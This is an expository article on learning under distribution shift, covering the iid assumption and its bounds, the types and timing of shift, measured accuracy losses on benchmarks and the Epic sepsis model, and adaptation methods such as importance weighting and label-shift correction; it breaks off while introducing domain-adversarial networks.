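# Learning under distribution shift: where the iid assumption fails and what adaptive methods can and cannot do

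## What the iid assumption guarantees and how data break it

Machine learning builds prediction rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. A developer collects cases with known answers (emails marked as spam or not, scans with a diagnosis attached), runs an algorithm that fits a rule to them, and applies the rule to cases without answers. This works only if the new cases resemble the old ones in the respects that matter. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of when such rules succeed, usually assumes that all examples, past and future, are independent and identically distributed (iid), meaning that each is a separate draw from a single fixed probability distribution.

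Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data a model encounters later. Most deployed systems face it, because fraudsters change their methods, sensors age and customers lose interest. *Prospective Learning* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) calls the iid assumption "neither testable nor believed to be true in practice". Some methods that relax the assumption adapt a model to a known new target distribution, some train it on varied data in the hope of making it robust, some keep updating it, and a few are designed to predict how the distribution will change. Each drops a different part of the assumption, so it helps to know what the full assumption guarantees.

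### From a sample to a predictor

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the standard set-up with a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to pick out tasty papayas at the market. The input x is a papaya's colour and softness, and the label y is "tasty" or "not tasty". The training data are the n papayas that the newcomer has examined and eaten. A predictor h is any function from colour and softness to a label. A loss scores each prediction, here with 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right.

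The newcomer cares about the risk L(h), the expected loss of h on a new papaya from the island, which for this loss is the error rate. Computing the risk requires the island's true distribution of papayas. The training error, the average loss on the papayas already eaten, is easy to compute, and empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the predictor that minimises it. Even the best possible predictor may make some errors, since two papayas of the same colour and softness can taste different. The Bayes risk is the lowest risk that any predictor could reach with the information available.

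ERM can fail badly if the choice of predictors is unlimited. A rule that gives the recorded answer for any papaya identical to one in the sample, and answers "not tasty" for all others, has zero training error. On an island where half the papayas are tasty and no two are identical, its true error is 50%. This is overfitting, and the standard remedy is to choose a restricted set of candidate predictors, the hypothesis class H, before looking at the data.

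### The finite-class bound

Suppose H contains a finite number |H| of predictors, the loss lies between 0 and 1, and the n training examples are iid. Then, with probability at least 1−δ, every predictor h in H satisfies

$$|\hat{L}(h) - L(h)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\hat{L}(h)$ is the training error and L(h) the true one. Take 1,000 candidate predictors, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 examples. The logarithm of 2 × 1,000 / 0.05 = 40,000 is about 10.6. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.023. So with 95% confidence, no candidate's training error is more than about 2.3 percentage points away from its true error.

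The bound holds for all the candidates at once, so it holds for whichever one ERM picks. On the sample, that choice may look 2.3 points better than it is and the best candidate in H may look 2.3 points worse, so the choice is at most 4.6 points worse than the best. Theorists call such a result probably approximately correct, or PAC. It is "probably" correct because the bound can fail on an unrepresentative sample, with probability δ, and "approximately" correct because ERM's choice may still be slightly worse than the best.

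Searching a million candidates would widen the gap only to 3.0 points, from 1.4 for a single predictor chosen in advance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the effect of searching the class as depending on the logarithm of |H| rather than on |H| itself. For large models, however, the number of examples required becomes absurd. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David get a rough count for a model with d adjustable numbers by noting that a computer stores each in 64 bits, which makes at most 2^(64d) distinct predictors. With a million parameters, the formula would then require some 42 billion examples to bring the gap down to 2.3 points. Networks do far better in practice, and finer ways of measuring a class explain some of the difference. But the finer bounds in Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) rest on the same assumptions about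 the data, which are the concern here.

### Where the proof uses each half of "iid"

Take one predictor, chosen before the data arrive, and let $Z_i$ be its loss on example i. The question is how likely the total loss is to exceed its expected value by nε or more. For any positive λ, Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds a times its mean with probability at most 1/a) gives

$$P\Big(\sum_i (Z_i - E[Z_i]) \ge n\varepsilon\Big) \le e^{-\lambda n \varepsilon}\; E\Big[\prod_i e^{\lambda (Z_i - E[Z_i])}\Big]$$

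The next step uses independence to replace the expectation of the product with the product of the expectations. Hoeffding's lemma bounds each factor by $e^{\lambda^2/8}$, and choosing λ = 4ε turns the right-hand side into $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Including deviations in the other direction doubles this bound. The union bound (the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances) multiplies it by |H|. Setting the result, $2|H|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula above.

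Without independence, the average of identically distributed variables can fail to approach their mean. Seldin asks readers to construct a case where the average always stays at least one half away from the mean. One solution is to toss a fair coin once and record the result n times, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The mean is 1/2, but the average is 0 or 1 however large n gets. Real data sets contain milder forms of dependence. For example, ten thousand frames of a single video carry far less information than ten thousand independent examples.

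The calculation so far does not use the assumption that the examples are identically distributed. Hoeffding's inequality holds for independent variables with different distributions, and the average loss then settles near the average of their expected values. The assumption is needed to replace that average with a single expected loss, L(h). If the training examples came from many distributions, the guarantee applies to their mixture, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David set as an exercise for the case where one labelling rule covers them all. The error on any one distribution can be higher than the error on the mixture. A model of electricity demand with 5% error on an even mix of winter and summer days might have no error in winter and 10% in summer.

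Seldin lists a separate assumption, often overlooked when people say "iid", that new examples come from the same distribution as the sample. In Seldin's example, a language model learns from *The Wall Street Journal* and then has to read Twitter, which violates this assumption even if the training set is perfectly iid. Checking the training data cannot show whether the assumption holds, because it concerns data that do not exist yet. Testing on a random held-out part of the data, as is usual, cannot show it either, because the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. For product reviews collected over several years, Seldin suggests training on earlier reviews and validating on later ones, which at least gives an estimate of how much the data have been changing over time.

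### Covariate, label and concept shift

The sources of trouble are mostly mundane. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, list biased sampling (someone assembling a set of handwritten characters throws out the illegible ones), a changing environment, a change in how people measure or describe things, and the arrival of classes that were absent from training. To see what such events do to a predictor, it is useful to split the joint distribution of inputs and labels, which one can do in two equivalent ways:

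$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

Covariate shift changes P(x), the frequency of the inputs, but not P(y|x). *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) gives the example of a weather model trained in autumn that starts to receive winter readings, while any given reading still indicates the same weather. The best prediction for each input has not changed, so a single predictor could in principle serve both seasons. The added errors come from inputs that were rare in training, where the model had few examples to learn from.

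Label shift changes P(y), the frequency of the labels, but not P(x|y). For example, flu becomes more common in winter, but its symptoms stay the same. Suppose that 90% of people with flu have a fever and 10% of people without it do. When 5% of patients have flu, a patient with a fever has a 32% chance of having it. When 30% of patients have flu, that chance rises to 79%, so the best guess for a patient with a fever changes from "no flu" to "flu". Label shift therefore usually changes P(y|x) too.

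Concept shift changes the relation between input and label. In the pure case, P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same. According to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), this can happen when people define a class relative to some frame of reference. For example, buyers today would not call a phone fast if it had a processor that counted as fast ten years ago. For such an input, no single label is correct in both periods, and more data from the old period cannot help.

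The natural factorisation depends on the direction of cause and effect. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) pairs P(x)P(y|x) with predicting effects from causes, and P(y)P(x|y) with predicting causes from effects, as when a doctor infers a disease from symptoms. Choosing between them often requires this kind of background knowledge. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) studies how to estimate class frequencies in a new population, and under its assumptions the data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Covariate and label shifts can also occur in sequence. In any order, they produce what *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) calls factorizable joint shift, in which the ratio of new to old probability is a function of x times a function of y.

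Terminology varies between authors, which often causes confusion. In the literature on data streams, "virtual drift" means covariate shift, and "real drift" means any change in P(y|x). Tamang and colleagues also count new classes as concept shift, such as when a fox appears in the data for a classifier whose only classes are dog and cat.

### The course of change over time

The factorisation compares the distributions before and after a shift but leaves out how the change unfolds over time. Label shift, for example, may be seasonal, as with flu, or it may be a single permanent change. For a learner that has to plan ahead, the timing can matter more than the type of shift, because only some patterns of change leave evidence in past data.

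In a single jump, the data follow one distribution up to some moment and another from then on. *When to Retrain* (2026) gives the example of a fraud pattern that changes overnight, and a pandemic that changes what people buy is another. The data contain no earlier jump from which to estimate the date or direction of this one, so a learner can only detect it quickly and react.

Slow drift gives more warning than a sudden jump. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) describes a common model that mixes an old and a new distribution, with the share of the new one following an S-shaped curve. Over the nominal length of the transition, that share rises from about 12% to 88%, and examples from both distributions arrive interleaved. Tastes that change over several weeks might follow this pattern. The start of such a change is no easier to predict than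 a sudden jump, but once the change is well under way, one can extrapolate the rising share. When drift has no consistent direction, forecasting is harder, and the best forecast of next month's distribution is often the current one.

With a trend, the rule itself moves a little at every step, in a steady direction:

$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 + v\,(t - t_0)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters of the process that generates the data, and v is the speed at which they change. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) makes the same distinction between a mixture, in which two mechanisms coexist, and a trend, in which one mechanism keeps changing slightly. Khan and Sadaoui give the slow effect of a changing climate on crops as an example of a trend. Past data reveal a trend, and extending it gives a reasonable forecast as long as the speed stays constant. A learner that only averages recent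 data doesn't extend the trend, so it trails a steady one by a constant distance.

Recurrence offers the most to a learner that can use it. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) gives the example of weekday and weekend patterns in public transport, and shops have holiday seasons. If the timing is regular, two or three cycles may be enough to predict the next. Many adaptive methods discount data by age, so they forget an old pattern before it returns and must relearn it. Irregular recurrence is predictable only at short range. In one example from De Silva and colleagues, a label flips with probability 90% at each step. Given the current label, a forecaster can be right 90% of the time one step ahead and 82% of the time two steps ahead, but only 55% of the time ten steps ahead.

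Change can also be arbitrary. In the most general definition of a data stream, every example may have its own distribution, so past data provide no basis for forecasting future data. The standard worst case is an adversary who chooses each example to mislead the learner. Researchers therefore prove weaker guarantees, such as that the learner will do nearly as well as the best fixed predictor in hindsight.

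Finally, a model's own outputs may cause the change. When a navigation app sends drivers down an empty road, the road fills up. Fraudsters study what a detector lets through and adapt to it. Predicting such change requires a model of how people respond to predictions. Past data show only how people responded to earlier predictions, and a new model can provoke reactions that those data don't include.

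None of these boundaries is sharp. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) tried to define the usual verbal categories formally, but found that this required subjective thresholds, such as how fast a change must be to count as "abrupt", and that the categories seemed to assume calm periods between changes. It recommended measuring the size and duration of a change instead. The categories also depend on the time scale, since a yearly temperature cycle looks like a trend if the data cover only April to June.

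### The alternating-label problem

A toy problem from the experiments of De Silva and colleagues is useful for comparing methods, because every error rate in it can be worked out by hand. The input x is a single number, drawn uniformly from the two intervals [-2,-1] and [1,2]. In task 1 the label is the sign of x, so positive inputs have the label +1 and negative inputs −1. In task 2 it is the opposite. The tasks take turns, with a switch every 20 steps. Counting steps from t = 1,

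$$y_t = (-1)^{\lfloor (t-1)/20 \rfloor}\,\mathrm{sign}(x_t)$$

This is pure concept shift that recurs at regular intervals. The input distribution never changes, and half the labels are +1 in both tasks, so nobody could detect the shift from the inputs alone or the labels alone. There is no noise, so a perfect predictor exists at every step.

A fixed, or time-agnostic, predictor gives the same answer to the same input at every date. Its answer for a given x is right in one task and wrong in the other, so its error rates in the two tasks add up to 100%. Since the tasks take up equal time, its long-run average error rate is 50%, the same as coin-flipping. This is true for any model size and any amount of training data.

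The iid guarantee can fail badly when ERM trains on a single block. Let H contain only sign(x) and its opposite, and train on the 20 examples of the first block. ERM picks sign(x), which has 0% error on that block and 100% on the next. With two candidates, 20 examples and δ = 0.05, the finite-class bound limits the gap between training and true error to 33 points, but the actual gap is 100 points on data that begin one step after training ends. Training on a long stretch of history closes the gap only because the training error also rises to 50%. The bound then holds for the even mix of the two tasks, but it is of no use. De Silva and colleagues prove more generally that time-agnostic ERM does no better than chance on some processes.

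A learner that keeps updating does much better. Suppose it receives the correct label after every prediction and reverses its rule after two labels contradict it. It errs on the first two of the 20 steps in each block, for an average error of 10%. Reversing after one contradiction would reduce this to 5%, but the learner would then overreact in any problem with noisy labels. Both figures depend on prompt feedback. If each label arrives eight steps late, the learner that waits for two contradictions is wrong on ten of every 20 steps, the same error rate as a fixed predictor. If labels stop arriving, it can no longer update and becomes a fixed predictor itself.

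A learner with the schedule built in has an error of 0%. Once it has the phase of the cycle, it needs no fresh labels and can predict the label at step 10,000 as easily as at the next step. Its only extra input is the step number t, which almost any system that logs its data already has. In practice nobody supplies the schedule, so the learner would have to infer from past data that the labels alternate with a period of 20 steps, and rely on the alternation continuing.

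## How much accuracy real models lose when data change

At the first switch in the alternating-label problem, a model trained on the first block goes from 100% accuracy to 0%. Losses on real data are usually smaller, and their causes are harder to identify because the true rule is unknown. Researchers measure these losses by testing a model on data from a new source, place or period and comparing the result with its score on familiar data. The measured loss depends heavily on which score on familiar data they choose.

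### A new test set made by the old recipe

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that was for years the main test of image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set, ImageNet-V2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took candidate photos from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period. Paid online workers then marked the photos that showed the named object. The share of workers who mark a photo is its selection frequency, and the team chose 10,000 photos whose frequencies matched those of the original set.

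Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points, and the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Sampling error cannot explain the drop, since it is only about one point with 10,000 photos. Overfitting to the old test set, which researchers had used for years to choose between models, is also an unlikely cause. It should have hurt the newest models most, since they came out of the most tuning, but they lost slightly less than older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. This doesn't exclude an overfitting penalty that is the same for all models.

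The remaining explanation was the photos themselves. Recht and colleagues drew two more test sets from the same pool, this time favouring photos that more workers had marked. Average accuracy was 3.2 points below the original level on one and 2.1 points above it on the other, compared with 11.8 points below on the matched set. All three sets contain correctly labelled Flickr photos, so changing a detail of the selection rule was enough to move average accuracy by about 14 points.

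Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. With about ten workers per photo, selection frequency is a noisy measurement. The original ImageNet photos had already passed a screening, but the new Flickr candidates had not. A new photo that eight of ten workers marked is therefore more likely than an original with the same score to be a mediocre photo that scored high by chance. In an illustrative model from the paper, with one simple choice of parameters, a share n/(n+4) of the new set has the intended quality when n workers judge each photo. The remaining photos, 29% of the set for ten workers, are no better than unscreened candidates.

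The team then showed each photo to 40 workers. The original photos had an average selection frequency of 85.2%, and the new ones meant to match them had 80.7%. After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain 3.6 points (±1.5) of an 11.7-point drop. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from a harder test set. A similar experiment by Recht and colleagues gives some evidence against this. On CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images, people did about equally well on the old photos and on the new ones that models found hardest. That comparison did not cover ImageNet.

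### New hospitals, cameras and countries

Most deployed models face larger shifts than the one between two batches of Flickr photos. For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten data sets with shifts that occur in practice and trained standard networks on each with ERM. Six of the results are below.

| Task | What is new | Measure | Familiar data | New data | Basis of the familiar score |
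|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% | Held-out |
| Animals in camera-trap photos | Camera | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | Held-out |
| Code completion | Code repository | Accuracy | 75.4% | 67.9% | Held-out |
| Wheat heads in field photos | Place and time | Accuracy | 63.3% | 49.6% | Mixed training |
| Land use in satellite images | Year | Accuracy in worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% | Mixed training |
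| Wealth from satellite images | Country | Correlation with true wealth | 0.60 | 0.45 | Mixed training |

(Macro F1 penalises both missed and false identifications, and gives rare species the same weight as common ones.)

"Held-out" means that the familiar score is measured on examples from the training sources that were not used in training. This is easy to do, but the two scores then come from different test data. Koh and colleagues illustrate the problem with wheat, whose heads are harder to tell apart in regions where it grows more densely. A model trained in Europe might do worse on North American fields only because those fields are harder for any model. In the mixed design, they instead test two models on the new region, one of which also had examples from that region in its training data. The 13.7-point gap for wheat remains under this control. The 22.9-point gap for tumours had no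 such control, so part of it could be due to harder slides at the new hospital. Results at that hospital also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

Comparing against a model trained on mixed data can also understate the accuracy lost to shift. In the alternating-label problem, training on an even mix cuts the error on task 2 from 100% to 50%, so the comparison would show a loss of 50 points. The full loss is 100 points, because a model trained on task 2 alone would make no errors. In WILDS, models trained on the mixture did well on old and new data together, by the standards of each task. This suggests that the old and new labels do not flatly contradict each other, and that much of the loss comes from a lack of relevant examples.

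Koh and colleagues picked these data sets because the drops were large. They also examined real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including object recognition for self-driving cars in new locations and the sentiment of product reviews over time. The table therefore shows how bad natural shifts can be but doesn't estimate how often they do harm. The networks also date from 2020 or earlier, and a current model could start from a very different level of performance.

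### Later years

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones. A network that infers gender from American school yearbook photos scored 98.0% on held-out photos from before 1970 and 79.5% on later photos. Accuracy at classifying news headlines by topic fell from 79.4% to 70.4%, and accuracy at predicting whether a patient would return to hospital within 15 days fell from 73.0% to 61.3%. For classifying land use in satellite images, where the test years came directly after the training years, accuracy fell by only 4 points.

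Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20%, but when calculated from their scores for ordinary ERM training on the six tasks, the average drop is smaller, about 11.5 points or 15% of the starting score. They included only data sets with a substantial, gradual drop, so even the lower figure is probably high for a typical application. None of the 13 training methods they tried was consistently more robust than ERM.

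Accuracy loss did not always grow with distance in time. The yearbook models did better on photos from 1991–1996 than on photos from 1981–1986. The kind of shift also differed between tasks. Yearbook photos changed with fashion, which mostly affects the inputs. In another task, sorting research papers by title, the words "neural network attack" once pointed to computer security and later increasingly to machine learning, which is concept shift. In both tasks, the shift is visible only as a lower score.

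In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) simulated deployments at random dates to study how models age. They used 32 data sets from weather, hospital operations, airlines and finance, and four types of model, from linear regression to a small neural network. In each run they trained a model on one year of data and tested it after a random delay, then divided its squared error by its error at deployment. They did this 20,000 times and found that error rose with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and data set, though this figure doesn't measure how much it rose.

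Like Yao and colleagues, Vela and colleagues left out data with abrupt changes, in their case changes in the target variable, but some models still failed abruptly. On one data set, a neural network was accurate for about a year before its error rose sharply, while a linear model stayed accurate on the same data. They conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon, which drift in the data can trigger but not fully explain. That conclusion is too strong. A frozen model always gives the same answer to the same input, so its expected error can change only if the data do. A better explanation is that other parts of the data can change while the target variable looks stable, and that models differ in how much they rely on the parts that changed.

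Language models have a training cutoff, the date after which they have seen no text. *Temporal Generalization* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2025) compared a model trained once, in January 2012, with one updated every month, on news from March 2012 onwards. The model trained once had 30% higher perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. A 30% increase means the model needs about 0.38 more bits to encode each word or word fragment. Because both models were tested on the same articles, the gap cannot be due to harder articles.

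Madaan and colleagues tested models with 70 million to 770 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards, so the 30% figure should not be assumed to hold for current systems. They do say the problem also affects large models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. Any model that works from memory alone will inevitably lose some accuracy after its cutoff. For example, the right continuation of "the president is" may change after an election, and the older text does not contain the result.

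### Tabular data and missing variables

Tabular data, such as census or loan records, seem to suffer more from concept shift than images do. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied natural shifts in five tabular data sets with 86,000 model configurations, as part of the WhyShift project. They found that concept shift, a change in the relation P(y|x) between input and label, was the most common kind. Earlier benchmarks had implicitly concentrated on covariate shift, and Liu and colleagues warn that conclusions from them can fail when P(y|x) changes.

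*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) offers an explanation. A photo of a dog contains everything people need to label it, so they label it in much the same way wherever it was taken. But a table often omits variables that affect the label. Suppose a model uses education and occupation to predict whether someone earns above some threshold, and the table does not record whether they live in a city. Among people with a certain degree and job, 80% of city dwellers and 30% of others earn above the threshold. In a state where half of these people live in cities, 55% earn above it, so the best guess is "above". In a state where a tenth do, the share is 35%, and the best guess is "below". The best guess without the missing column differs between the two states, even though living in a city affects pay in the same way in both.

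The remedy depends on the kind of shift. Adding the missing column would help here, but adding more records from the first state would not. With covariate shift, extra examples of the rare inputs might be enough. Telling the two apart generally requires some labels from the new state, to check whether people with the same recorded inputs still have the same outcomes.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The usual measure for such a model is the AUROC, the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

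An external validation published in 2021 found a much lower AUROC of 0.63. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an AUROC of 0.65. Results varied widely between hospitals, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports external AUROCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, which is as good as advertised.

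Distribution shift is only part of the likely explanation. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists limited generalisability as one possible cause, along with two design problems. The model used antibiotics as an input, but a doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects infection already, so the model could score well by relying on the doctor's judgement. Developers had also compared its predictions with outcome labels that were not clinical. A stricter definition of sepsis could lower the score even at the hospitals that supplied the training data.

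Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on about 227,000 hospital visits at four US health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. All four had tuned the model first, so the improvement could have come from local data, a better design, or both. Even after tuning, the sites needed different alarm thresholds. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan would have to set its alarm at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

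### Estimating the loss without labels

A hospital that installs such a model has plenty of new inputs immediately but may wait a long time for reliable labels. Several methods are designed to estimate accuracy without new labels, using the inputs and the model's outputs. One of them, average thresholded confidence, starts with labelled data from the source. If the model is right on 90% of that data, the user finds the confidence level that 90% of its predictions there exceed. If only 75% of predictions on the new data exceed that level, the estimated accuracy is 75%. Another method uses how often different models agree, since widespread disagreement means many of them must be wrong.

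*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 29 data sets with 1,444 trained models. It measured how well each method ranked the models on each data set, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one. With artificial damage to small images, such as added noise, nine of the ten methods scored above 0.7. On ImageNet-V2, both confidence thresholding and agreement scored 0.99. On the WILDS tumour slides, confidence thresholding scored 0.30 and agreement scored −0.64, so using agreement to choose a model for the new hospital would have tended to select one of the worse ones.

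The methods did worst where models had learned a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training data but not in the new data. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, most blond people in the training photos are women. Models therefore tend to classify blond men as not blond, and do so with high confidence. A method that relies on confidence then counts these errors as correct predictions. None of the ten methods passed 0.7 on this group. To test this explanation, Yu and colleagues split another image set into groups without a strong spurious correlation, and the failure did not appear. This supports their explanation but does not prove it, because the two image sets also differ in other ways.

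A method can rank 30 models in the right order while overestimating the accuracy of each by 20 points, so a hospital can't learn from even a perfect ranking how accurate its model is, which is what it most needs to know. There are also losses that no method of this kind can detect. In the second block of the alternating-label problem, the inputs look the same as before and a frozen model answers them with the same confidence, so any such estimate would stay at 100% while the true accuracy is 0%. Detecting that loss requires labels, but a random sample of 100 newly labelled cases is enough to estimate current accuracy to within about 10 points, with 95% confidence, whatever kind of shift has occurred.

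## Adapting to a target whose unlabelled inputs are available

A developer who has unlabelled scans from a new hospital can use them to adapt a model as well as to estimate its accuracy. Unsupervised domain adaptation combines labelled data from a source with unlabelled inputs from the target, here the new hospital. Tamang and colleagues distinguish this from transfer learning, where some target labels are available, and from domain generalisation, where the developer has no target data.

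Unlabelled scans from new patients show how those patients differ from the old ones, but not their diagnoses. Every method must therefore assume that something about the relation between inputs and labels carries over from the source, and can fail badly when that assumption is false.

### Weighting source examples under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the whole relation P(y|x) carries over and only the frequency of the inputs changes. Write p_S(x) and p_T(x) for the probability of input x in the source and in the target, and ℓ for the loss. The target risk of a predictor h is then

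$$L_T(h)=\sum_{x,y} p_T(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,\ell(h(x),y)=\sum_{x,y} p_S(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\ell(h(x),y)$$

The second step only multiplies and divides by p_S(x). The result is an average over the source, with each loss multiplied by the weight w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x), so source examples are enough to estimate it. An input twice as common in the target as in the source counts twice. The derivation is valid only under covariate shift because it uses the same p(y|x) for both hospitals.

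Suppose that 80% of the source patients are young and 20% are old, while 30% of the target patients are young and 70% are old. A model errs on 5% of the young and 20% of the old in both populations. Its error is 8% on the source (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20%) and 15.5% on the target. The weights are 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for the young and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for the old. The weighted source error is 0.8 × 0.375 × 5% + 0.2 × 3.5 × 20% = 15.5%, so the developer gets the correct target error without target labels.

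Weighting can also change which model the developer should choose. Suppose a second model errs on 12% of young patients and 10% of old ones. Its source error is 11.6%, which is higher than the first model's, so ordinary ERM selects the first model. On the target, the second model's error is 10.6% and the first model's is 15.5%, so weighted ERM selects the second. Weighting helps less when the model is flexible enough to fit each group separately, because the best rule for each group is the same in both hospitals.

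When the inputs are scans, nobody can count how often each one occurs. A common solution is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. With equal numbers of both, an input's weight is the classifier's odds that it came from the target. In the example, 10,000 patients from each hospital would include 8,000 young ones from the source and 3,000 from the target, so the odds for a young patient are 3,000 to 8,000, or 0.375.

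The price of weighting is noise, because a few heavily weighted examples dominate the average. A standard rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For 10,000 source patients, this gives an effective sample size of about 3,900. The rule assumes that losses vary equally in both groups. Here they vary more among old patients, who have the large weights, so the real figure is nearer 3,000. If only 1% of the source patients were old, their weight would be 70, and the effective sample size would drop to about 200.

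Weighting works only if every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. If the source had no old patients, for example, there would be none to weight. Very large weights do not always prevent adaptation, however. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, cites regression results in which using one model's predictions as stand-in labels controls the target error even though the ratio p_T/p_S has no upper limit.

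### Correcting for label shift

Under label shift, the inputs typical of each label stay the same, so a classifier's confusion matrix carries over. This matrix C records how often the classifier predicts label i when the true label is j, and the developer can measure it on held-out source data. If q is the unknown list of label frequencies in the target, and m lists how often the classifier predicts each label there, then

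$$m = Cq, \qquad q = C^{-1}m$$

In the earlier flu example, 90% of people with flu and 10% of people without it have a fever, and the classifier predicts flu for anyone with a fever. In the source, 5% of patients have flu, while 34% of target patients have a fever. If q is the share of target patients with flu, then 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.34, which gives q = 30%. Counting the classifier's predictions would have given 34%.

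The developer can then correct individual predictions without retraining. Flu is now six times as common (30% instead of 5%), and its absence is 0.74 times as common (70% instead of 95%). For a patient with a fever, the developer multiplies the old chances (32% flu, 68% no flu) by these factors and rescales the results to add up to 100%. This gives the 79% chance of flu found earlier.

The correction depends on a reasonably good classifier. Here the two rates, 90% and 10%, differ by 0.8, so an error of one point in the measured share of fevers causes an error of 1.25 points in q. If the rates were 55% and 45%, the same error would shift q by ten points, and if they were equal, the matrix would have no inverse. The method also goes wrong if the symptoms change. If a new strain caused fever in only 70% of cases, a true flu rate of 30% would produce fevers in 28% of patients, and the old matrix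 would give an estimate of 22.5%.

If a developer assumed covariate shift in the original example, the same data would lead to a very different answer. The chance of flu given a fever would stay at 32%, and the estimated flu rate in the target would be only 11%. The developer would need medical knowledge or a few labels to tell which answer is right.

### A bound on the target error

Often neither assumption holds exactly. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that assumes neither. For a class H of predictors with two labels, every h in H satisfies

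$$L_T(h) \le L_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

Here L_S(h) is the source error. The term ½d(S,T) is the largest difference, over all pairs of predictors in H, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. It does not depend on labels. The last term, λ, is the lowest value of L_S(h*) + L_T(h*) over all predictors h* in H.

The proof uses the rate at which h and h* disagree. On the target, h errs only where h* errs or the two disagree, so L_T(h) is at most L_T(h*) plus their disagreement rate there. By the definition of d(S,T), that rate is at most ½d(S,T) higher than their disagreement rate on the source. They can disagree on the source only where one of them errs, so their disagreement rate there is at most L_S(h) + L_S(h*). Adding these inequalities gives the bound.

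One can estimate the half-divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, using only rules that pick out the inputs on which two members of H disagree. If the best such classifier errs on a share e of an even mix of source and target inputs, the estimate is 1 − 2e. It is 0 when the classifier can only guess, 0.4 when it errs 30% of the time and 1 when it is perfect. Limited samples add a further error term, which shrinks as the unlabelled samples grow. λ cannot be estimated from unlabelled inputs because it depends on target labels.

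The bound is often useless as a numerical forecast. In the hospital example, suppose that age group is the only input, that H contains every rule based on it, and that the first model is the best of them. The source error is 8%, the half-divergence is 50 points (70% old against 20%), and λ is 8% + 15.5% = 23.5%. The bound then allows a target error of up to 81.5%, although the true error is 15.5%. The bound was influential because researchers could see from it which quantities they might try to reduce.

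### Making source and target features look alike

A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) is meant to reduce the first two terms together. It has three parts. A feature extractor g turns each input x into a list of numbers, g(x). A label classifier predicts the label from these features and trains only on source examples. A domain classifier takes the features of both source and target inputs and predicts which of the two domains each input came from.

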